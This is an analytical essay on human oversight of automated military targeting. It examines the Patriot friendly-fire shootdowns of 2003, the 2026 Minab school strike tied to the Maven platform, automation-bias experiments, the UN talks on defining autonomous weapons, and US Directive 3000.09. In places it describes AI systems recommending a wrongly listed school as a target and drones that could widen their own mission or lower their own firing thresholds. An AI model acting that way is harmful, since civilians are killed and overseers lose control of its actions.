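On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), as the jet began to descend, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado met them.

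According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot crews see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, not the aircraft themselves. This crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an "identification friend or foe" signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code, and got no reply. The Tornado's crew didn't know that their transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted version of the check.

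The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace. They fired, and the Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

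The British board of inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the missing communications and the faulty transponder. US Central Command found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two conclusions are compatible because the crew did what the Army had taught them to do, and the board counted that training among the causes.

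### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before a Patriot fired. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they left the computers in automatic mode but ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which looks like a sensible human check.

Electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. His order caused the first available launcher to fire, destroying a Navy F/A-18, although no one had decided to attack.

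An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, finding that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist with decades of experience with the Patriot, thought this finding was hindsight bias. He had warned in 1992 that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less to mistake for a target. He called the Patriot's version "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly.

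The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights over Iraq and only nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. The Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft. That was only about one in every 20,500 flights, but it meant that two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. SKYNET had the same base-rate problem with couriers.

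The board called for more operator control, but also judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage. Hawley accepts that people can't directly control every step of stopping a ballistic missile, because the process is too fast and complex. An army might therefore allow automatic fire against missiles and require a person's approval against aircraft. That rule would not have saved either aircraft, because the computer misidentified both as missiles.

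Operators who are given more control also need the skills to use it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their skills in tracking aircraft had declined. A general later asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep people vigilant through a day of boredom that ends in one minute of panic.

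### The school in Minab

A school doesn't move, so people can check it long before an attack. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182.

The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong, although the government has not formally accepted blame. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that within a week, the military's own early damage assessments pointed to a US strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

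There is also good evidence that the intelligence was out of date. US databases listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, whose compound was next door. But a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), shows that builders had added separate entrances by early 2016, and Google Earth images show an outdoor play area as early as 2017. Anyone who compared the database with recent images would have had reason to doubt the listing.

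The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports, citing CNN's sources, that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts for users to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, according to the text of CNN's report in Egypt Independent. Because the sources are anonymous, this account is less certain than the age of the intelligence.

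AI's role in the strike is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan (2026) summarises the same investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline overstates the blame placed on AI. Officials involved in an unreleased review named overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts.

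Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that people, not AI, were at fault. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a human made the final decision. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models were to blame, and that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

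These accounts are largely compatible. Maven could have recommended the site because a database wrongly listed it as a military facility, and an officer could then have approved the strike because the recommendation looked well supported. The strike would then have involved a human decision, a database error and overreliance on AI. Petraeus's remark concerns who approved the strike, but what that person checked beforehand matters more.

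If CNN's sources are right, the software gave a correct warning and people overrode it, which also makes it less clear that they trusted software too much. A platform that blocked a target until somebody had verified it again would have given commanders less freedom, but it might have saved the children.

AI may have contributed mostly by increasing the number of targets. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports, citing the Washington Post, that officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war, though it is unclear whether the school was one of them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies what militaries already do.

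The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have since made to the platform. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the military's main databases. The changes should help if people act on the flags, but more warnings would not have stopped commanders who were willing to ignore the ones they already had.

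### What the Pentagon told its critics

People in Washington were still arguing about the strike that autumn. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Yeshiva World reported six days later that the Pentagon answers such criticism by saying that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that human commanders decide on every strike.

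Both statements can be true, because the witnesses did not deny that somebody approves each strike. They doubted that approval amounts to control when targets arrive faster than people can check them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, made a similar point to O'Connor, calling the time operators have to review intelligence "exceedingly small". The Pentagon could address this doubt by publishing how long reviews take and how often officers reject a target.

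### Do people trust machines too much?

The Patriot crews trusted their computer, as they had been ordered and trained to do. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment in 2022 to find out how far people defer to a machine without such orders, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe that study in *What is Human in Judgment?* and repeat it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

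Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds each. They gave an answer, usually received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as well tested or still in training.

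In the nine-country study, people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much (automation bias), while those with more experience judged it better. Few participants were near the expert level, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered the study's questions about AI correctly.

For the comparison with West Point, Kahn and colleagues used only the 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice for themselves:

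| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all AI-advised rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all AI-advised rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

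The cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice. They also rightly gave more weight to a well-tested adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often as they did for one still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference.

The last row is meant to measure algorithm aversion, the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues conclude that this was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but their count almost certainly includes people who were right from the start. The cadets had 516 AI-advised rounds, and the advice was correct in about half, or 258. The researchers counted 229 of these as aversion. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong almost nine times out of ten, yet they got 77% right in practice. In most of the 229 rounds, the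 cadets probably agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

Algorithm aversion can still kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people according to O'Connor. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its identification under extreme stress. Telling officers to distrust software would therefore be a poor remedy for automation bias.

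The experiment gives some reason for optimism about training, but it doesn't prove that training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers who differed from the public in many ways and took the survey three years later. The experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they miss a danger when the machine gives no alert. It didn't test people who had already approved many targets that day.

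That matters because a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues also cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen Maven get 200 targets right has good reason to trust the next recommendation, and may not notice when a recommended target is a school. More accurate software can therefore make its supervisors worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

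### How many minutes per target?

Even a perfectly calibrated officer needs time. If a team divides a day's targets among its members, the most time it can spend on each is

minutes per target = 60 × officers × hours worked ÷ targets.

The table assumes 12-hour shifts in which officers do nothing but review. The two higher rates are roughly Maven's average in the Iran war and its total for the first day.

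| Officers | 100 targets a day | 340 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 minutes | 2 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 20 | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 12 hours | 3.5 hours | 72 minutes |

Suppose that a serious check takes two hours, because someone has to find recent images, compare them with the database and look for civilians nearby. Twenty officers working 12-hour shifts can do 120 such checks in a day. If they have to approve 1,000 targets that day, the other 880 get little more than a signature. If 20 of the 1,000 are wrong and the officers choose which to check at random, they will fully examine only two or three of those 20 on average. Checking all 1,000 in a day would take 167 officers.

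A single commander who approves all 1,000 has 43 seconds for each, not much more than the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer reported spending on a name from Lavender. This may be reasonable if the staff have already done the work. But then the commander's approval adds very little protection of its own, and someone told that "a human made the final decision" learns almost nothing about how carefully anyone checked.

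The same arithmetic suggests that Minab was avoidable. The 20 officers could have fully checked 1,000 fixed targets in nine days if they had started before the war, and the school had been separate from the base for about a decade. An army can have more time to check each building if it starts earlier, adds staff or strikes fewer targets. None of this would have helped the Patriot crew, who would still have had only one minute even with a hundred more officers.

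### What makes a review real

Four conditions seem to separate a real review from a formality, though the evidence for them varies:

- The reviewer needs enough time. The Tornado is the clearest case, since the British inquiry thought a short delay would probably have corrected the computer's mistake. Time isn't sufficient, however, because the record of the Minab site was out of date for years and nobody fixed it.
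- The reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the system under review. This has the best support. The Patriot crew had little besides the computer's symbol and an unanswered signal, and the inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues also cite research which found that the designs that best reduce automation bias get users to verify the advice independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely.
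- The reviewer needs the power to refuse, and it has to work in practice. The evidence here comes from individual cases. The launchers on standby gave the tactical director a real veto, but he gave it up by accident because he misunderstood what his order would do. In Minab, the alerts could be ignored by anyone senior enough.
- Somebody needs to record refusals and find out afterwards which decisions were right. Support for this is mostly argument, since none of these cases or experiments compared units that kept such records with units that didn't. Lewis told O'Connor that without checking results, a military can't know whether its tools make things better or worse.

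The last condition was missing after Minab. CNN's sources said that Central Command shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it. The military also didn't order the usual third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace that stage and that the failures went back years.

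A record of refusals can also be hard to interpret. If officers reject none of 1,000 targets, the list may be accurate, or the officers may not be checking it. An army could find out which by secretly adding a few targets it knows are wrong, with a safeguard to prevent any strike on them, and counting how many the officers catch.

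## The United Nations talks: defining weapons by what they can do

No treaty specifies how much time or evidence an officer needs when reviewing a target, and none deals specifically with weapons that attack without any review. Countries have tried to agree on rules for such weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), CCW members began meeting about autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal expert group in 2017. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

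The expert group, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its task was to write "elements" that a future agreement could contain, beginning with a definition of the weapons. The definition it adopted depends on what a system can do without a person and doesn't mention AI or intelligence. It can therefore include a crude weapon and exclude a highly intelligent system that only gives advice.

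### How the definition changed

The main draft from late 2025 is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), named after the expert group's initials. The group adopted its final report at a session on 4 September 2026 that ran into the next morning. On that last day, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that diplomats still doubted there would be an agreement. The definition is in paragraph 25 of the report, and differs from the December draft in several ways:

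| Part of the definition | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| How weapons and other components fit together | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" |
| What the system does | Can identify, select and engage a target | Is "capable of" doing this |
| Death | Only a note, that a non-lethal use doesn't exempt a weapon | The system must be able to kill, though not every use has to |
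| Human role | No operator intervenes in these tasks | No human operating the system intervenes |
| Effect of people choosing targets | Setting the target's parameters doesn't exempt a weapon | Setting a category doesn't exempt it, but choosing a "specific group of targets" can |

The definition's wording on death was a compromise. South Korea wanted the main sentence to mention lethal force, and Israel welcomed the change, according to United Nations transcripts. Panama objected that the law of armed conflict also protects civilians from injury and protects their property. As adopted, the definition covers a drone that can kill a truck's crew, even when it hits an empty truck, but not a device that can only jam radios.

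The change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" may matter more. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have counted as functionally integrated with it, but the two do operate together. In den Bosch told the group that both phrases meant the same thing, which Sari doubts.

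He also points out that in a network, one sensor may find a target, a program may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it. The combination that counts as an autonomous weapon could therefore change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the definition might include software that is merely capable of contributing to such an attack. Countries that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons, so they might have to review software that nobody had thought of as a weapon.

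### Capability instead of purpose

Shortly before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch stated the group's understanding of paragraph 25 for the record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that neither a system's intended purpose nor its main function affects whether the definition covers it. The group had discussed and rejected definitions based on purpose or function. In the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland had warned that adding a reference to design would create a loophole.

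In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet. A manufacturer could truthfully describe the battery's automatic mode as a defence against missiles, but the chair's test is based on what the weapon can do, which includes shooting down an aircraft with a pilot inside.

A capability test also works better when a system's role expands, because it has to be applied again whenever the system changes. Maven began as a way to label drone video, and under a definition based on its original purpose, it might still count as an aid for video analysts.

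But it is unclear what counts as "capable". Many remotely controlled armed drones could probably find and attack targets by themselves after a software update. The definition covers most armed drones if it includes what they could do after an update that nobody has written yet. If only the current settings count, an army could exempt a weapon by switching off one function, then switch it back on when a war starts. A sensible reading would include functions that are already installed, even when they are off.

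### Applying the test to three systems

Lavender could rank people by score but could not attack them, so it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, however many deaths followed from its scores. The same model would become part of an autonomous weapon if the Israeli army connected its list to drones that tracked and killed everyone above the cut-off without human approval.

The Maven targeting platform can send a target's details and an order to fire to the Army's artillery computers once an officer has approved the strike. The combination of platform and gun falls outside the definition as long as the officer has to act. It would fall inside if Maven could send the order by itself to a gun that fires without a crew and, on the reading above, this would be true even if commanders normally kept the approval step on. A government could have disputed this more easily under the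 December wording, by arguing that the gun works without Maven and so the two aren't functionally integrated.

Adding a language model to the platform would not by itself change whether it meets the definition. A simple script that forwards every detection to an automatic gun meets it, but an agent that reads every intelligence report and recommends three targets does not.

A crew that gives a drone a target profile for enemy artillery and sends it to search a valley chooses the type of target but leaves the drone to select the vehicle. In den Bosch made clear that such a drone is an autonomous weapon. A drone that can only follow the one tank its pilot has picked is not an autonomous weapon.

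The "specific group of targets" lies between these cases. The chair explained it as a group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified. A commander who sees a column of ten enemy trucks and sends a drone against that column has chosen a specific group, while one who sends it against any enemy trucks in the area has chosen only a category.

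Ireland, Brazil and Pakistan worried that this exemption was too broad, because a person's assessment gets less reliable the longer and further a weapon flies. If the drone needs 40 minutes to reach the column, two trucks may have left and a civilian bus joined by then. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would have required a person to pick each truck, but the final text kept the looser phrase.

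The exemption also fits awkwardly with the rest of the definition. The same drone can often attack either a chosen column or any truck it finds. If the test is capability, the drone is an autonomous weapon in both cases, but the exemption seems to depend on how the commander uses it. Governments could easily disagree about which part of the definition takes priority.

### Weapons that change their own mission

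Under one measure in the December draft, countries should ensure that a weapon can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The draft didn't define mission parameters, but the measure before it listed limits that people should set, including the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

If operators sent a drone to destroy radars in a valley within one hour, it could fly around a cloud of smoke without changing its mission. But if it found no radars and attacked trucks instead, it would have given itself a new category of target.

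Learning during use could cause a similar change gradually. A drone might start by requiring 90% certainty and lower this by one percentage point each time it calculates that it missed a real radar. No single adjustment looks significant, but after 20 of them the drone attacks at 70% certainty. To notice the change, an army would have to compare the current setting with the original one. The draft let each country decide how much change was "significant".

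The measure appears to have survived in some form. Just before the report's adoption, Türkiye put on record its understanding that paragraph 36(d), on mission parameters, did not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had already authorised. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the Washington Post, as summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), lists the measure among the deletions.

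An exception for navigation is reasonable, but one for self-protection could be broad. A drone allowed to attack whatever threatens it can attack targets that no person chose, perhaps including a farmer who points a hunting rifle at it. Its operators would have authorised the general rule without foreseeing that case.

Other deletions may make the measure harder to enforce. US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the text, according to the Post's sources, after the UN switched off its cameras and asked outside observers to leave. They removed a requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch says the references to explainability and traceability also disappeared. Testers must be able to predict a drone's behaviour to know that it will stay within its mission. Investigators checking afterwards whether it did need a record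 of any settings it changed.

Even a strict version would cover only changes that a weapon makes to itself. People made the changes to Lavender and Maven. Israeli commanders widened Lavender's set of targets, and the Pentagon had language models connected to Maven. The December draft partly addressed such changes in a separate clause, under which countries should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. Replacing a drone's classifier with a general-purpose model would surely qualify. An officer could still lower a cut-off score in a decision-support system without a review, because the system isn't a weapon.

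### The gap for decision-support systems

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that the group's draft definition would not cover AI-enabled decision-support systems. It also reported the argument that the talks should include them anyway, because the group's mandate covers emerging technologies "in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons and these systems raise similar legal and humanitarian concerns. SIPRI gave Israel's reported use of such systems in Gaza as an example.

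The example of the Patriot's two modes in Blanchard and Bruun's 2025 comparison for SIPRI shows how little separates decision-support systems from autonomous weapons. The two also share many sources of error. A classifier trained on data that mislabels rescue workers as targets will give rescue workers high scores whether the result goes to an officer or to a drone.

There are good reasons to treat decision support separately from weapons, though. When a person approves each strike, somebody can already be held responsible under existing law. Decision support also includes maps, databases and formulas for an aircraft's range, so a treaty that restricted all of it would be unworkable, and governments that resist rules for weapons would resist these even more. A narrow treaty may protect more people than a broad one because governments are more likely to adopt it.

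The worst documented harm has come from systems that a definition based on autonomy would leave unregulated. A person approved the strikes based on Lavender's list, and the Pentagon maintains that commanders decide on every strike made with Maven. If strict rules applied only to autonomous weapons, an army could avoid them by having an officer approve every match in a few seconds, even though such a review protects nobody.

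According to the Post, one deleted provision would have required people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Read strictly, this would have banned autonomous weapons, since a weapon that waits for someone to review each target isn't autonomous. Its supporters may have meant that people should review the kinds of target beforehand. Either version might have helped, because it could have applied to Lavender and Maven as well as to drones, without applying to maps or fuel calculations.

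### The Red Cross proposal to protect people

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover any that a person's presence, proximity or contact would trigger, or "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons". The first part closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. The second part would cover a weapon that uses a camera to recognise human shapes, and arguably a drone that homes in on a particular person's phone.

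The Red Cross gives three main reasons:

- It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't seriously risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
- Police forces might adopt them. Human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, which a weapon that fires on a match can hardly judge.
- Armed groups and criminals could obtain and misuse them.

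The second reason became more pressing in September. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text narrowed its scope from international law as a whole to the law of armed conflict, which doesn't govern ordinary policing.

The Red Cross would also restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its counterexample is a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are using it but, unlike a tank, it can lose that status, and it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a weapon finds it. Earlier drafts contained a similar restriction, but the draft report of July 2026 left it out.

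Opponents can object that the ban would oddly let an autonomous weapon target a tank, killing the crew inside, but not a soldier walking beside it. Supporters can reply that a tank is much stronger evidence of a lawful target than a human shape, because civilians rarely drive tanks, while a farmer and a soldier can look almost identical to a heat sensor.

Another objection is that the ban would prohibit weapons in the few places where they might work well. The best example is the Korean border zone, where Velez-Green defends using the sentry gun. Even there, requiring a soldier to approve each shot could keep most of the gun's benefits, unless an attack came too fast for the soldier to respond.

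Russia objects to new prohibitions in general. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. This might be true of a weapon that recognises missile launchers more reliably than a tired crew does, but the claim is much less convincing for weapons that recognise people, because whether someone is a lawful target often depends on what they are doing or trying to do.

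The Red Cross has the stronger argument, but its proposed ban is narrower than it sounds. It would prohibit a sentry gun that fires at human shapes by itself. Lavender's profile represented people more directly than any gun's does, but the ban wouldn't affect it because an officer had to approve a strike after the system scored someone.

### The November 2026 conference

The expert group's report went to a November conference in Geneva, where the CCW's parties had to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 countries in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. By the middle of the conference, 98 countries supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

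Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leading a push to finish a treaty within a year. Austria had argued in September that, without one, countries would interpret the law in their own ways. They already do this when deciding how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful.

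Russia argued that existing law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions, and that each country should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. The United States has also argued for years that existing law is enough, and has its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. Both are right that the law of armed conflict covers these weapons, but where the law requires care without specifying how much, leaving the details to each army preserves the differences that worry Austria.

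Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the conference's main proposal got weaker over the week:

| Time | What countries would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
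| Friday night | Work on "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference adopted the last version. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes the result as more talks without a firm commitment.

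Russia and the United States already had a veto over binding rules, contrary to Løvold's conclusion that they gained one. Even if the conference had agreed to negotiate a protocol, any party could have blocked the finished text. The majority lost a deadline and an agreed purpose, and delegates can now spend the next round arguing about whether they are writing a treaty.

The word "elaborate" doesn't rule out a treaty. In 2019, the UN General Assembly passed a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. But that committee could put disputed points to a vote.

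### Talks outside the convention

Countries that want binding rules could negotiate them outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority could then agree on a ban, perhaps including the Red Cross's proposed protection for people. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure to leave if they expected to fight an enemy that used such weapons.

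Broader talks cover military AI as a whole, and the main series outside the UN is Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At its summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a non-binding declaration of principles, but the United States and China did not. The principles concern human responsibility, testing and clear chains of command, and can apply to a system that recommends targets as well as to one that attacks them.

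The General Assembly has also opened separate talks on military AI, which can cover decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven without first establishing that they are weapons. The Assembly decides by vote, so neither Russia nor the United States can block a resolution there, but its resolutions on weapons don't bind governments.

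## US policy and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Beyond the general law of armed conflict, the limits on American autonomous weapons come mostly from Pentagon policy and the Pentagon's contracts with suppliers. In 2026, President Donald Trump ordered an update of that policy, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over two restrictions in the company's terms reached two federal courts.

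### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The latest rules known for certain are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and sets conditions for building and using such weapons.

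The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, and as semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The same weapon can meet both definitions, because the first depends on what it can do and the second on what it is meant to do. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The military could change how it uses them just by issuing a new order.

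The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They don't have to judge each target individually. For example, a commander can exercise that judgement by concluding that the only guns in a valley are the enemy's before sending a drone to search it for artillery.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revised directive left this phrase as ambiguous as it had been in 2012. The criticism is fair, since nobody could tell from the phrase whether 43 seconds per target is enough. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job was to update the directive in 2022, defends its wording as adaptable to new technology.

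Pentagon officials have encouraged the belief that a human is always in the loop. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is false by the usual definition, in which a person commands each use of force, and true only if switching the weapon on counts as being in the loop.

Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Developers have to test the weapon realistically and show that it will stay within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review and leaves others out altogether:

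| System | Does it need the senior review? |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has picked | No, provided it has no autonomous mode |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | No; local defence is exempt |
| Device that finds and jams enemy radars by itself | No; non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment is exempt |
| Drone that searches a valley for artillery | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives it for an urgent military need |
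| Mine | No; the directive doesn't apply |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | No; the directive doesn't apply |

The exemption for local defence makes sense when missiles arrive too fast for people to approve each shot. But although it requires human supervision, it doesn't require that the supervisors have time to catch a mistake. A Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode would probably qualify, and Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

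In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, annotates the new text and describes it as the first major update since 2012. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart and a working group to guide weapon developers, but Breaking Defense found that it imposed no major new limits. The Pentagon repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the review, so outsiders can't judge whether the review has ever stopped a bad weapon. The directive binds only the Pentagon, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't cover the police or the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

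### Why software that recommends targets falls outside

The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A program that nominates buildings for attack isn't a weapon system if an officer has to decide whether to act on each nomination. So its developers don't need the senior review, even if it nominates a thousand buildings in a day.

A drone that will destroy perhaps five vehicles needs approval twice from three of the Pentagon's busiest officials, while a platform that helps officers choose 13,000 targets in 38 days doesn't need their approval. This is odd, even though those officials couldn't review every program that helps someone choose a target, and other Pentagon rules and the law of armed conflict still apply to such software. If the wrong entry in the database behind the Minab school strike had been in a drone's target library, the directive's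 testing rules would have applied to the drone.

As under the UN group's definition, the answer changes once software can send its choices straight to a weapon that fires without approval. A developer could keep an approval button in the design to avoid the review.

### The January memorandum and the attempt to rewrite the rules

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued a memorandum on AI strategy in which he encouraged the department to become an "AI-first" force. In a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this language can't forbid a use that the law permits.

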